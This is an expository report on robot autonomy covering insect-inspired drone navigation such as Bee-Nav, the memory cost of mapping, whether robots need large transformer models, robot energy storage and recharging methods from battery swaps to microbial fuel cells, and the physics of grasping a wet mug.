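Recognising places the robot has already visited stops errors from building up indefinitely, but it takes a lot of computation and memory. The software has to search a growing store of places and correct a growing map. Using the map to navigate requires more software to plan a path and follow it. Van Dijk and colleagues put the memory needed at hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes for spaces of only tens of square metres.

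Ou and colleagues measured the memory and processing power needed to map a hall of 30 by 40 metres with ORB-SLAM 2, a popular program known for its efficiency. The map took up about 600 megabytes, and the program fully used two of a desktop computer's processors. The test covered only map-building, not navigation.

A map gives a robot abilities that insect-like methods don't. The robot can plan the shortest path between any two places on the map, even if it has never taken that path, and its owner may want the map for other purposes. If the robot only needs to go out and come back, most of this is wasted.

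### Drones that navigate like insects

At Delft University of Technology, van Dijk and colleagues flew a 56-gram drone whose processor has 192 kilobytes of memory. On the way out, the drone takes a panoramic picture every metre or two. It averages each picture from top to bottom into a single row of brightness values and keeps only the broadest variations in that row, which take up 16 bytes. On the way back, it flies towards each stored place by path integration, then compares its view with the stored snapshot to remove the error before moving on.

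Earlier robots had to take snapshots close enough together for one to lead directly to the next. When the Delft researchers tried this on the same drone, the snapshots had to be 25 centimetres apart, and the drone flew so slowly that its battery ran out. With path integration between snapshots, the drone could follow a 56-metre route using 0.65 kilobytes of stored information, or 1.16 kilobytes per 100 metres. But it can only retrace its route, and in a corridor with plain walls it can't correct errors in its position along the corridor's length.

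The drone's processor runs at 168 megahertz. At about one instruction per cycle, that is roughly 170 MIPS, which falls between Moravec's two figures for a honeybee, 50 MIPS by weight and nearly 1,000 by neuron count. By his reckoning, a computer with about a bee's power can do a modest version of something bees do. Personal computers had that speed by the mid-1990s, and a larger robot could have carried one. By 2000 a ground robot called Sahabot 2 had tried both path integration and visual homing in the desert, but Ou and colleagues note that these were separate experiments and that later studies did not combine the two. For the next two decades, robots mainly lacked a good method for this skill, along with processors and cameras light enough for tiny drones.

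Ou and colleagues, also mostly at Delft, published a way to combine them in May 2026. They call it Bee-Nav, and it imitates the short learning flights that honeybees make before they forage:

1. The drone flies around its home, taking panoramic pictures and using path integration to keep track of the home vector.
2. A small neural network learns to estimate the home vector from a picture.
3. The drone flies off to do its work and heads straight back by path integration.
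4. Drift leaves it near home but not quite there, so the network guides it the rest of the way.

The network only needs to learn a small area, because it only has to guide the drone at the end of the trip. In simulations with the drone's actual drift, 99 per cent of return flights ended within a circle that covered 3.84 per cent of the total flight area and had a radius of about a fifth of the drone's range. With a compass and more accurate path integration, a circle covering 0.24 per cent of the area was enough, with a radius of about a twentieth of the range.

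The drone got within half a metre of home on all 17 real flights of 30 to 110 metres, though with so few flights its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80 per cent. It made only nine longer flights, over a large open field, succeeding in four of five on calm days and two of four in strong wind.

The researchers also gave the drone help that the success rates don't reflect. They prepared the open field by adding objects as landmarks, and in most experiments they trained the network on a laptop on the ground after the learning flight. Training on board also worked, but they tested it only in a 10-by-10-metre indoor arena.

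Real bees also get lost. In one set of 46 tracked foraging flights that Ou and colleagues reanalysed, ten bees never came back. But a honeybee that knows its area can fly straight home after an experimenter moves it partway through a trip. Path integration alone can't do this, because it doesn't detect the move, and Bee-Nav's network recognises only the surroundings of its one home. In simulated forests, the network sometimes worked from 2.5 times the radius it had learned. Bee-Nav would therefore probably fail the part of the thirty-day test in which an experimenter carries the robot elsewhere on the plot.

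| Method | Memory | Distance or area | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map made with ORB-SLAM 2 | 600 MB | Hall of 30 by 40 m | Desktop, two processors fully busy |
| Mapping by a tiny drone, the most efficient example that Ou and colleagues cite | 500 kB | Area of 4 by 5 m | Low-power AI chip |
| Remembered route, van Dijk and colleagues | 0.65 kB | 56 m | 168 MHz microcontroller |
| Bee-Nav, smaller network | 3.4 kB | Flights of 30–110 m | Raspberry Pi 4 |
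| Bee-Nav, larger network | 42.3 kB | Flights of 200–600 m | Raspberry Pi 4 |

The memory figures for ORB-SLAM 2 and the Delft drones cover only the stored map, route or network. Bee-Nav also needs about 90 kilobytes for each camera image it processes. Even so, its larger network and one image together use less than a four-thousandth as much memory as ORB-SLAM 2's map.

Power use is harder to compare because the researchers reported it less carefully than memory use. A Raspberry Pi 4 draws a few watts, while Intel rates the desktop processor in the mapping test at 125 watts. Van Dijk and colleagues mention a custom chip that estimates its own motion from camera images using 2.4 milliwatts, but it can't remove drift because it doesn't recognise places it has already visited.

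### Opteran and other specialised systems

Opteran, a company that grew out of research at the University of Sheffield, promotes copying insect brains much more directly. Its co-founder James Marshall studies bees and was the senior researcher on the Sheffield model. In Kahn (2022), *Why honeybees may be the key to better robots and drones*, the chief executive, David Rajan, claims that Opteran's system needs 1 kilobyte of memory to navigate about as well as SLAM, which typically needs 5 to 250 megabytes per square metre. The company says it has tried its technology on drones, self-balancing bicycles, a dog-like robot and vehicles that inspect blast sites in mines.

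These are company claims, and much of the technology was secret at the time. Rajan did not say how large an area the kilobyte covers. His figure for SLAM fits the estimate from van Dijk and colleagues. However, the map of the Delft hall took about half a megabyte per square metre, a tenth of his lowest figure. A kilobyte is believable for a short route, since the 56-gram drone used less.

Insects need so little computing for three reasons, according to the University of Sheffield's announcement of a review that Marshall wrote with researchers from Delft and Washington. Their bodies and sensors do some of the work that would otherwise require computing, they move in ways that make sensing easier, and their nervous systems suit the calculations they have to do. Engineers can copy this last feature in hardware. The European Commission describes an insect-inspired chip that works out its own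 position from a light sensor and its speed. One of its developers says it "can only do one task", which keeps it small and efficient.

### Do robots need large models?

Marshall and Barron (2025) argue in *Are transformers truly foundational for robotics?* that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models and many robot foundation models, are a poor basis for autonomous robots. A transformer learns which parts of its input matter most for predicting what comes next. Marshall works for Opteran, so he has a commercial interest in an alternative.

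They first argue that a transformer has little built-in structure, so it has to learn almost everything from data, and they expect each further improvement to need exponentially more data. They estimate that running even a reduced language model with 8 billion parameters can take 20 to 100 gigabytes of memory. They also expect transformers to keep making confident errors, and those errors do more damage when a machine acts on them. People would then have to supervise the robots or stay away from them.

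They contrast this with a bee, whose brain has fewer than half a billion synapses, judging from the fruit fly's wiring. The bee can fly without practice and needs only about twenty minutes of flight around the hive to learn to navigate there. They attribute this to the structure of its brain. One part processes polarized light, another tracks heading, and others handle smell or memory, each exploiting regularities in its own kind of information. They argue that engineers can learn that structure by studying the brain.

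Two of Marshall and Barron's arguments look weaker now. Helix runs a 7-billion-parameter network on a robot's low-power chips, so memory is less of an obstacle than they suggest. They also say that transformers match inputs to outputs without reasoning, but Zador and colleagues point out that language models solve open problems in mathematics, which makes that claim hard to maintain.

The best argument for large models is that what they learn from some tasks can help with others. A circuit that guides a drone home would not help a robot fold a shirt. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute study that compared a broadly trained model, adapted to each task, with specialist models trained for one task each. Across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, the broad model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks. Anthropic found that its strongest general models could help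 a robot's control network with tasks the network couldn't do alone, but their supervision made it slightly worse at other tasks. Both results concern handling objects, where a robot meets far more variety than it does on the way home.

Marshall and Barron make the stronger case on navigation, at least when a robot only has to return to a known place. That problem has the same structure every time, so it makes sense to build the structure into the robot. Rivière and Denain likewise observe that purpose-built systems already work well for delivery and underwater navigation. Built-in structure helps less as instructions become more varied. For example, a robot sent to find "the room where we had lunch" needs knowledge that no insect circuit contains.

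Bee-Nav borrows the bee's strategy of learning flights and path integration, but uses an ordinary artificial neural network for recognition. Ou and colleagues found that Bee-Nav performed better than a method modelled on the insect brain's mushroom bodies, which suggests that engineers need not always copy insect brains as closely as possible. Marshall and Barron want researchers to revisit the "bitter lesson", the view that general methods with more computing eventually beat methods with built-in knowledge. Bee-Nav supports them only in part, because its designers built in the strategy but left the details to training.

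### Where robots already find their way

Commercial robots navigate in many places, mostly using methods unlike an insect's. Rivière and Denain rated navigation the most mature of the three areas they assessed in February 2026. The table gives their ratings for three tasks and lists other systems they discussed but did not rate.

| Use | Rating, February 2026 | What robots were doing | Remaining help and limits |
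|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying people inside buildings | Pilot deployment | Driverless wheelchairs took passengers between floors at Narita Airport | Mostly mapped buildings, a data link to the lifts and possibly fixed routes |
| Delivering food | Pilot deployment | Wheeled robots worked in parts of Japan, and drones in a few American cities | Small zones; wheeled robots sometimes got stuck in the road |
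| Working underwater | Production deployment | Small submarines inspected pipes and filmed the seabed | About two hours of battery life |
| Robotaxis | Not rated | Carried paying passengers | Limited areas and, in some cases, human monitoring |
| Mine trucks | Not rated | Thousands hauled material at remote mines | Some human oversight |
| Mars craft | Not rated | The helicopter Ingenuity made 72 flights, and the rover Perseverance drove itself across rough ground | No possibility of physical repair |

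Even the two pilot ratings involve robots doing real work. Aethon's delivery robots travel between floors in hospitals, and Amazon's Proteus moves loads of up to 400 kilograms around warehouses where people also work. But no single robot had shown everything the indoor task requires, including opening doors and using lifts, and hardly anyone had tested these robots in buildings they had no map of. The Delft drones learn a new home in one short flight, but they are experimental, so Bee-Nav's publication in May 2026 is no reason to raise a deployment rating.

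The underwater rating is more impressive because nobody can rearrange the seabed for a robot. Hydrus, a small submarine that costs about $45,000, can dive to 300 metres and moves at 1.5 knots, or about 2.8 kilometres an hour. It records video and labels it with precise locations. Its maker has published no reliability figures, but Rivière and Denain infer from years of commercial use that it works well over 99 per cent of the time.

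Nobody can fly a helicopter on Mars by remote control from Earth because signals take minutes to arrive. Ingenuity had to stay stable and land by itself, and nobody could have picked it up after a crash. Ingenuity and the underwater vehicles show that robots can navigate autonomously outside orderly places like warehouses. The robotaxis and delivery robots have a harder problem in one respect, because they share their surroundings with people who move unpredictably.

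### Why navigation came first

Navigation requires less precision than handling objects. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Handling objects is also much harder because the robot has to control the force of contact, which it rarely has to do when navigating.

The Delft experiments show how much error a navigating robot can tolerate if it keeps checking its position. A drone flying home gets closer as long as its direction is off by less than 90°. If it is off by 40°, which is about as bad as Bee-Nav's network usually got near home, each one-metre step still brings it about 77 centimetres closer. It then takes another picture and chooses a new direction, so even a quite inaccurate network can lead the drone to within half a metre of home.

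Simulation results also transfer to real robots better in navigation than in manipulation. A simulator for a flying robot mainly has to reproduce where things are and how they look, and it can leave out most of the friction and deformation that matter for a robot hand. In Bee-Nav's simulated forests, every attempt that started within the learned area succeeded, as did all 48 homing flights in the real indoor arena. Outdoor flights matched the simulation less well because sun glare interfered with the network and wind tilted the camera.

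This tolerance applies much more to position than to recognising obstacles. A delivery robot can drive 10 centimetres to the left of its planned path without anyone noticing, but a robotaxi that fails to detect a cyclist may not have time to correct the mistake. This helps explain why driverless trucks could become common in remote mines while robotaxis still worked only in limited areas, sometimes with people monitoring them.

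## Getting and storing energy

A faster computer helps less with getting energy than with the other two things the thirty-day test requires. Almost every robot runs on a battery, and most walking robots have to recharge or replace it within a few hours, using equipment that people installed and electricity that people generated.

### The energy budget

A robot's running time is the energy it stores divided by the power it uses:

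running time = stored energy / (power for moving + power for sensing + power for computing)

Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* gives the battery capacity of the company's latest humanoid as 2.3 kilowatt-hours and the robot's running time as five hours "at peak performance". The robot therefore uses 460 watts on average.

Figure doesn't say how much of that goes to the computer. NVIDIA specifies 40 to 130 watts for the Jetson Thor T5000, so a humanoid's computer might plausibly use a similar amount. If Figure could replace a 40-watt computer with one that used no power, the robot would run for about five and a half hours. If the original computer used 130 watts, the same change would let the robot run for seven hours, which is still less than an eight-hour shift.

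The proportions are similar in a much smaller machine. *ToddlerBot* (2025) describes an open-source humanoid whose computer and camera use about 15 watts, while its motors use about 60 watts when it walks. If the computer and camera used no power, the robot could walk for an hour and a quarter on a charge that now lasts an hour. In laboratory use the battery lasts three to five hours, because the robot isn't walking for much of that time.

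Robots also use energy when standing still. *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1* (2026) reports that the G1, a humanoid weighing about 35 kilograms, draws 135 watts at rest. A person weighs about twice as much but uses roughly 80 watts at rest, including the brain. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people to do a task, which increases the energy lost to idle power. If a G1 takes 30 minutes to do a job that takes a person 10, its idle power over the extra 20 minutes adds up to 45 watt-hours.

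*Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025), a review of research from 2020 to 2024, sorted 79 studies by the part of the robot that each identified as the main user of energy. Motors were the main user in 54 studies and computers in 11. These figures count studies and don't measure how much energy each part used. Motors usually use most of the battery's energy in robots that walk, fly or lift things, but computing could use more in a robot that mostly sits still and runs a large neural network.

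### Cost of transport

Engineers and biologists compare the efficiency of moving bodies by their cost of transport, the energy needed to move a unit of weight over a unit of distance:

cost of transport = energy used / (weight × distance)

Cost of transport is a plain number because its units cancel. An ideal machine lifting a robot by one metre uses energy equal to the robot's weight times one metre. A robot with a cost of transport of 0.25 uses a quarter of that energy to travel one metre.

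The best walking robots now have a lower cost of transport than people. In November 2024 RAIBO2, a four-legged robot from the South Korean university KAIST, completed a marathon on one battery charge in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds. Its cost of transport was 0.25, compared with about 0.37 for a person. The Asia Business Daily's *This Time, a Quadruped Robot Takes on the Marathon Full Course Again* (2024) put the previous longest run by a four-legged robot at about 20 kilometres.

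The marathon was a record for efficiency more than for autonomy. KAIST says the team included someone with a controller, and team members each covered ten-kilometre stretches of the course. RAIBO2 was closer to autonomy before the race, when it walked a stored GPS route at the university's stadium for 4 hours and 40 minutes.

An earlier walking robot, Ranger, went even further, covering 65 kilometres in 31 hours. In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) put its cost of transport at half that of a walking person. But Ranger needed a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it. Burden and colleagues conclude that animals still have greater range than robots outside controlled environments, and that they are also more agile and cope better with damage or rough ground.

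Insects are also independent without moving efficiently. A honeybee burns roughly 10 milligrams of sugar an hour in flight. At 25 kilometres an hour, a bee weighing 100 milligrams has a cost of transport of between 6 and 7, about 25 times that of RAIBO2. Flying takes a lot of energy relative to body weight, especially for small animals, but a bee can refuel wherever it finds nectar.

### Batteries, fat and sugar

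ToddlerBot has two battery options, which store about 140 and 220 watt-hours per kilogram, while animal fat tissue stores about 9,700. Burden and colleagues estimate that fat has about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a robot's batteries, after allowing for losses when the body turns fat into ATP, the chemical that powers muscles.

That comparison leaves out the energy wasted by muscles and motors, and muscles waste much more. *Towards Enduring Autonomous Robots via Embodied Energy* (Aubin, Gorissen and colleagues, 2022) gives efficiencies for delivering stored energy and for turning it into movement. A lithium-ion battery delivers 90 per cent of its energy and an electric motor turns 75 per cent of that into movement, which makes 68 per cent overall. Body fat delivers 41 per cent of its energy and human muscle turns 25 per cent of that into movement, or about 10 per cent overall.

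The table combines their efficiencies with typical energy contents. It is based on the better of ToddlerBot's batteries and on the assumption that sugar has the same losses as fat.

| Energy store and what it drives | Energy stored per kilogram | Share that becomes movement | Movement per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion battery, electric motor | 220 Wh | 68% | 150 Wh |
| Nectar with 40% sugar, muscle | 1,800 Wh | 10% | 190 Wh |
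| Dry sugar, muscle | 4,600 Wh | 10% | 470 Wh |
| Fat tissue, muscle | 9,700 Wh | 10% | 1,000 Wh |
| Petrol, engine | 12,000 Wh | 29% | 3,500 Wh |

Counting only the energy that becomes movement, fat is about seven times as good as a battery. Burden and colleagues give higher efficiencies for both muscles (about 30 per cent) and motors (over 90 per cent), which would reduce their figure for fat's advantage from 50 times to about 17.

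Nectar is only slightly better than a good battery as an energy store, because most of it is water. In the hive, bees evaporate much of this water, turning the nectar into honey that is about 80 per cent sugar. A forager's advantage over a battery-powered drone therefore comes less from the fuel it carries than from its ability to find more.

Petrol ranks above fat in the table, although Burden and colleagues rate metabolism at more than twice the energy per kilogram of a combustion engine. They compare the energy metabolism delivers to the muscles with the energy an engine delivers as movement, so they leave out the muscles' losses. The table leaves out the weight of the engine and tank. Engines are also hot, heavy and hard to shrink, which is why most small robots use batteries. Aubin and colleagues mention one exception, an 88-milligram crawling robot with an artificial muscle that runs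 on methanol.

Burden and colleagues find that batteries deliver more power for their weight than metabolism or engines do, which helps with jumping and lifting. Animals also don't refuel especially fast. Filling a petrol tank supplies energy at least ten times as fast as charging a battery or digesting food. The speed of digestion limits people who run every day for a hundred days to about 40 kilometres a day.

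A vehicle's or an animal's range depends on how much of its body is fuel, how much energy the fuel holds and how efficiently it moves:

range = (fuel as a share of body mass × energy per kilogram of fuel) / (9.81 × cost of transport)

Energy is in joules, and 9.81 is the strength of gravity in newtons per kilogram. A robot as efficient as RAIBO2, with a fifth of its mass in the better batteries, could walk about 66 kilometres. A person with a fifth of their mass in fat could in theory walk about 1,900 kilometres. The body also burns fat at rest, so nobody would get that far without eating. But the person stores so much energy that being less efficient than the robot hardly matters.

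### Using the battery as part of the body

Adding batteries to a robot gives diminishing returns, because the robot has to carry them and needs a stronger frame. Aubin and colleagues propose storing energy in parts that the robot needs anyway. Animals do this with fat, which also insulates them and protects their organs. Building flexible batteries into the wings of one flapping-wing robot increased its operating time by 250 per cent. A soft robotic fish used a single liquid to store energy and to move its fins by hydraulic pressure, and it could swim for more than 36 hours.

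Figure does something similar on a larger scale. The battery's steel and aluminium case forms part of the robot's torso, which saves weight elsewhere. This and other changes raised the energy density of the company's batteries by 94 per cent over three generations of robot, though the first generation's bulky modules, carried in an external backpack, left a lot of room for improvement.

A more radical idea is a robot that consumes parts of its own structure as fuel. Aubin and colleagues warn that the structure might burn unevenly. If one part failed early, the robot could collapse with much of its energy unused. It would also be hard to repair, so they think the approach is better suited to disposable devices.

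### How long robots ran in 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain wrote that the best four-legged robots ran for about two hours per charge, as did long-endurance flying and underwater drones. Wheeled robots lasted 10 to 20 hours but struggled on slopes and rough ground. RAIBO2 had already walked for more than twice as long as the best four-legged robots on their list, but it was a research robot built for endurance.

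Humanoids generally last a little longer. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech responded to criticism of its U1 robot's battery in July 2026 by saying that full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026). Figures from other companies mostly agree. Boston Dynamics (2025) lists four hours for its Atlas robot, or two with heavy lifting, and Agility Robotics lists up to four for its warehouse robot Digit.

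Some companies now advertise robots that can work a full shift, but these figures depend on the conditions. TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) reports a large improvement on UBTech's own summer figure. *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the robot covers the eight hours with two batteries, each of which takes 30 seconds to replace. TechRepublic's *Galbot's S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* reports that the S1's figure comes from laboratory tests at an average of 60 per cent speed.

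Computing power has grown much faster than stored energy. Faisal reports that the Walker S3's on-board computer can perform 2,070 trillion operations a second, six times as many as its predecessor's. The energy density of Figure's batteries nearly doubled over three generations.

Agility Robotics is trying to get around this by making its robots charge faster. Ticong (2026), in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, reported in August that the company wanted its next robot to work more than 20 hours a day. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026), reported in October that the new Digit should work for 90 minutes after charging for nine, a ratio of 10 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for the current one. If the robots did nothing except work and charge, the new ratio would allow nearly 22 hours of work a day, up from 16.

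These are design targets. In August the company planned to deliver the first robots to customers in December 2026, but by October it expected early trials in the first half of 2027.

Fast charging also has drawbacks. A robot that uses 500 watts for 90 minutes needs a charger that supplies at least 5,000 watts to recharge in nine minutes. Stuff (2025), a technology magazine, points out that charging this quickly heats batteries, shortens their lives and often needs heavy equipment. The new Digit would charge more than 14 times a day. UBTech rates each of the Walker S3's batteries for 3,000 charges, which would last about seven months at that pace. According to IT之家, batteries from Agility's supplier, Nyobolt, combine fast charging with a long working life, but the October announcement didn't give the number of charges.

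### From swapped batteries to digested flies

A robot with a long battery life still needs more energy eventually. The table lists ways of getting energy, starting with those that depend most on people. The figures for digestion are rough estimates.

| Method | Example | Power | Duration | What people provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping batteries | Atlas | No figure published; a swap takes three minutes | Two to four hours per battery | The swapping station, spare batteries and electricity |
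| Docking | Figure 03 | 2 kW | Five hours after a charge of at least 70 minutes | The charging stand and electricity |
| Wall sockets | PR2, 2009 | Up to about 1.8 kW from an American socket | Nine sockets in under an hour | Ordinary building wiring |
| Power lines | Danish inspection drone, 2024 | Depends on the current in the cable | More than two hours of repeated flights | The electricity grid |
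| Sunlight | Mars rover Opportunity, 2004–2018 | Up to about 140 W | More than 14 years | Plans sent from Earth |
| Waves | Wave Glider, 2011–2012 | Waves push it directly; solar panels run the electronics | About a year | Steering by satellite link |
| Digestion | EcoBot-II, 2004 | About a milliwatt at most | Several days on eight flies | The flies |

Atlas walks to a station and changes its own battery. One spare is enough to keep it running continuously, because a battery charges in an hour and a half and lasts at least two hours. Figure has put charging coils in its robot's feet, so the robot can recharge by stepping onto a stand. Both robots can keep themselves powered without help for as long as the equipment works, but only in a prepared environment.

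Self-charging is much older than fast computers. The turtle-like robots that Moravec recalled were the work of William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol who built the first two in 1948 and 1949. Each "tortoise" had a light sensor, a touch sensor and a circuit with two valves (the glass tubes that came before transistors). It moved towards moderate light and turned away from very bright light. Its hutch contained a charger and a bright lamp:

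1. With a full battery, the tortoise approached the lamp, found it too bright at close range and wandered off.
2. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive to light.
3. The lamp no longer counted as too bright, so the tortoise went into the hutch and touched the charging contacts.
4. Once the battery had charged, the lamp drove it out again.

Charging from a wall socket requires less preparation of the surroundings than charging from a dock, but more skill from the robot. In the early 1960s engineers at Johns Hopkins University built a machine, later known as the Hopkins Beast, that roamed the white corridors of their laboratory. When its battery ran low, it looked for the black cover of a wall socket and plugged itself in by feel. It used a few dozen transistors and no computer. The PR2, built by the Californian company Willow Garage, had cameras, a laser scanner and far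 more computing power. In 2009 it opened eight doors in an office on its way to the nine sockets in the table. The extra computing power did help here, because it let the PR2 deal with ordinary doors and sockets that the Beast could not have used.

Power lines, which reach far beyond buildings, can recharge a drone. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark built one that finds a cable with its sensors, flies up to it from below and grips it. An alternating current in the cable produces a changing magnetic field, and a magnetic core that closes around the cable turns this into electricity for the battery. When the battery is full, the drone lets go and carries on inspecting the line. This method suits a drone that inspects power lines, but it would not help a robot that works away from them.

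Sunlight is available almost everywhere, but it provides little energy per square metre. On a good summer day, a square metre of ordinary solar panel produces about one kilowatt-hour. Figure 03 would need 2.3 square metres of panel to work for five hours a day, and about 11 to work around the clock. A panel of 0.3 square metres, roughly what might fit on its back, would power about 40 minutes of work a day, and clouds could cut that to ten minutes.

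Machines that run on sunlight are therefore very light or very slow. The Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft with a 25-metre wingspan that weighs about 75 kilograms, stayed in the air for 67 days in 2025, controlled by a crew on the ground. The rover Opportunity crossed Mars at a few centimetres a second and spent most of its time standing still. NASA had planned for 90 days, but the mission lasted more than 14 years, partly because wind blew dust off the solar panels. It ended when a dust storm blocked the sunlight. Opportunity is the best evidence that a robot can get its own energy for a very long time, although people on Earth chose where it went.

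Insect-sized flying robots are harder to power. In 2019 Harvard researchers flew the RoboBee X-Wing on solar cells alone. It weighed about a quarter of a gram and used 110 to 120 milliwatts, but it needed light about three times as strong as full sunlight and flew for less than a second at a time. It had no battery, so it could not have flown through shade.

The Wave Glider travels across the sea without generating power for propulsion. It has a float joined by a cable to a set of fins several metres below. Waves lift the float, and the fins turn the up-and-down motion into a forward push. One of these craft travelled from San Francisco to Australia in about a year. Waves, like sunlight, provide energy that no one has to deliver, so the craft can keep going until its parts fail.

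Robots that digest organic matter come closest to getting energy the way animals do. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* describes a robot from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, built in 2000, that was meant to catch slugs and use them as fuel. It caught slugs easily, but its methane fuel cell would never have produced enough energy to run it.

The same laboratory then built the EcoBots, which use microbial fuel cells. Bacteria in each cell break down food and release electrons, which flow through a circuit as a small electric current. EcoBot-II ran on dead flies. It stored charge until it had enough to move a little, measure the temperature and send the reading by radio. It covered about ten centimetres an hour.

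The robot's lack of power has little to do with how well it was programmed. A housefly contains perhaps 100 joules of chemical energy, so eight flies contain about 800. Spread over a week, that would supply 1.3 milliwatts if the bacteria converted every joule into electricity, but they convert only a fraction. A G1 humanoid at rest uses about 12 million joules a day, the energy in more than 100,000 flies. In 2010, EcoBot-III ran for seven days and could take in food and water and get rid of waste, but its builders had supplied the food and water.

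### When to stop work and look for energy

An animal or robot that gets its own energy has to decide when to stop what it is doing and refuel. A foraging bee first has to consider whether a trip will bring back more sugar than it burns. A bee flying at 25 kilometres an hour burns 10 milligrams of sugar an hour, or 0.4 milligrams a kilometre. If it brings back 30 milligrams of nectar that is 40 per cent sugar, it has collected 12 milligrams of sugar. It burns 2.4 milligrams on the round trip if the flowers are three kilometres away. If they are 15 kilometres away, it burns all 12 and the colony gains nothing. Bees also take honey from the hive as fuel before they leave, and they take more when the flowers are further away.

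For a robot with a dock, the main problem is uncertainty about the trip back. Suppose a delivery robot is two kilometres from its dock and uses an average of 50 watt-hours a kilometre, so the trip back takes 100 watt-hours on average. Wind, hills and detours make the amount vary, with a standard deviation of 20 watt-hours. If the variation follows a bell curve, a robot that turns back with 100 watt-hours left will run out on about half its trips. Turning back with 147 left reduces that to about one trip in a hundred, and 162 to about one in a thousand.

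The right margin depends on how bad it is to get stranded. The robot should raise its reserve until the work lost by holding back another watt-hour outweighs the expected reduction in rescues. If needing a rescue is as bad as losing 1,000 watt-hours of work, the best margin is 49 watt-hours above the expected need. If it is ten times as bad, the best margin is only 65. So a robot can be very careful about running out without holding back much more energy, provided it has a good idea of how much its trips vary. In a new place it lacks that knowledge, so it has to keep a larger reserve or stay closer to the dock until it has made some trips.

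The robot also has to decide when to stop charging, because lithium-ion batteries charge more slowly as they fill up. Suppose a battery runs a robot for five hours, and the first 80 per cent of a charge takes 40 minutes and the remaining 20 per cent takes another 40. The robot gets more work done in a day by leaving at 80 per cent, unless the round trip to the dock takes more than 72 minutes, in which case it should wait for a full battery.

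Animals face a similar choice. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov showed that an animal should leave a patch of food that is running out when its rate of energy gain there falls to the average for its surroundings, including travel time. The further apart the patches are, the longer it should stay in each. Unlike a docked robot, a bee on a flower also faces the risk that the next flower is empty.

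Grey Walter's tortoise made the decision with two valves, but it responded only to its battery and the light, not to its distance from the hutch. This hardly mattered in a small room, but on the open plots of the thirty-day test, a robot that ignored distance could run out of power before it got back. A solar robot there would also have to keep enough energy in reserve for several dark days, and might do best to leave its roof unfinished when the weather worsened.

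### What more computing could improve

Better software can make a battery last longer by choosing a flatter route, waiting for the wind to drop or finding a gait that wastes less energy. RAIBO2's developers trained its walking controller to save energy, though they also redesigned its legs and motor circuits. More computing could also help a slow robot finish sooner and so use less energy on idle power.

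However, the gains from software are limited. If motors use 80 per cent of a robot's power and better control saves a fifth of that, the robot runs 19 per cent longer. A battery of the same weight with twice the energy would let it run twice as long. The extra computing can also use up some of the energy it saves. If it draws 40 watts on a robot that uses 460, better control has to save more than 40 watts elsewhere before the robot runs longer.

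More onboard computing will not change how much energy a kilogram of battery holds or how much sunlight falls on a square metre. Burden and colleagues know of no fundamental barrier to power sources that store more energy than fat and deliver it faster than today's batteries. Laboratory computers may well help chemists find such sources, but a robot already in the field would not benefit until someone replaced its battery.

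## Handling objects

Manipulation means grasping, moving, joining or reshaping objects. A robot needs it to plug itself into a wall socket, and building consists almost entirely of it. Robotic manipulation improved quickly in 2025 and 2026, but it is still much less reliable in homes than in warehouses. An on-board computer can do the arithmetic for a simple grasp in far less than a millisecond. Robots lack computing power less often than they lack information about the object, such as how slippery it is, or a hand that suits it.

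### One grasp, step by step

Suppose a robot with two narrow fingertips takes a wet mug from a draining rack and puts it on a shelf. The mug weighs 300 grams and is 8 centimetres across.

1. The robot finds the mug with its cameras. They show only the near side, so it has to guess what is behind. If the handle is there, a finger may hit it.
2. The hand moves towards the mug and starts to block the view from the robot's head. A camera on the wrist or in the palm helps with this.
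3. The fingers close. If one touches the mug well before the other, it may tip the mug over.
4. The fingers squeeze until friction can carry the mug's weight. With too little force the mug slips, and with too much something delicate would break.
5. The arm lifts the mug. If the fingers hold it far from its centre of mass, it swings round in their grip.
6. The hand lowers the mug and lets go. If it opens too early, the mug drops. If it goes too low, the arm presses the mug into the shelf.

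Each finger pushes inwards on the mug, and friction stops the surface from sliding past the finger. The most friction a finger can provide is its push multiplied by the coefficient of friction, a number that depends on the two materials and on whatever lies between them. With two fingers, the mug stays put if

weight ≤ 2 × coefficient of friction × push of each finger

The mug's weight is about 2.9 newtons. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5 when the mug is dry, each finger has to push with at least 2.9 newtons. If water and soap lower the coefficient to 0.2, each has to push with at least 7.4 newtons. A fast lift raises both figures, because the fingers also have to accelerate the mug. A robot can squeeze a mug hard, but a ripe tomato of the same weight might split at 5 newtons. The robot could pinch the tomato if it were dry but would have to support it from below if it were wet, and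 a picture may not show whether it is wet.

Friction also determines how accurately the fingers have to be placed. If they close along a line that misses the mug's centre, they press on surfaces that curve away from them, and the squeeze tends to push the mug out. With the same coefficients, the fingers can miss the centre by about 18 millimetres when the mug is dry but only 8 when it is wet. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who guessed from videos that robots trained on demonstrations were precise to about 1 to 3 centimetres. That precision would sometimes be enough for the dry mug, but not for the wet one.

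If the mug slips free, it falls 5 millimetres in about 0.03 seconds and 5 centimetres in 0.1 seconds. People usually tighten their grip before any slip is visible, because nerve endings in their fingertips respond to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slide.

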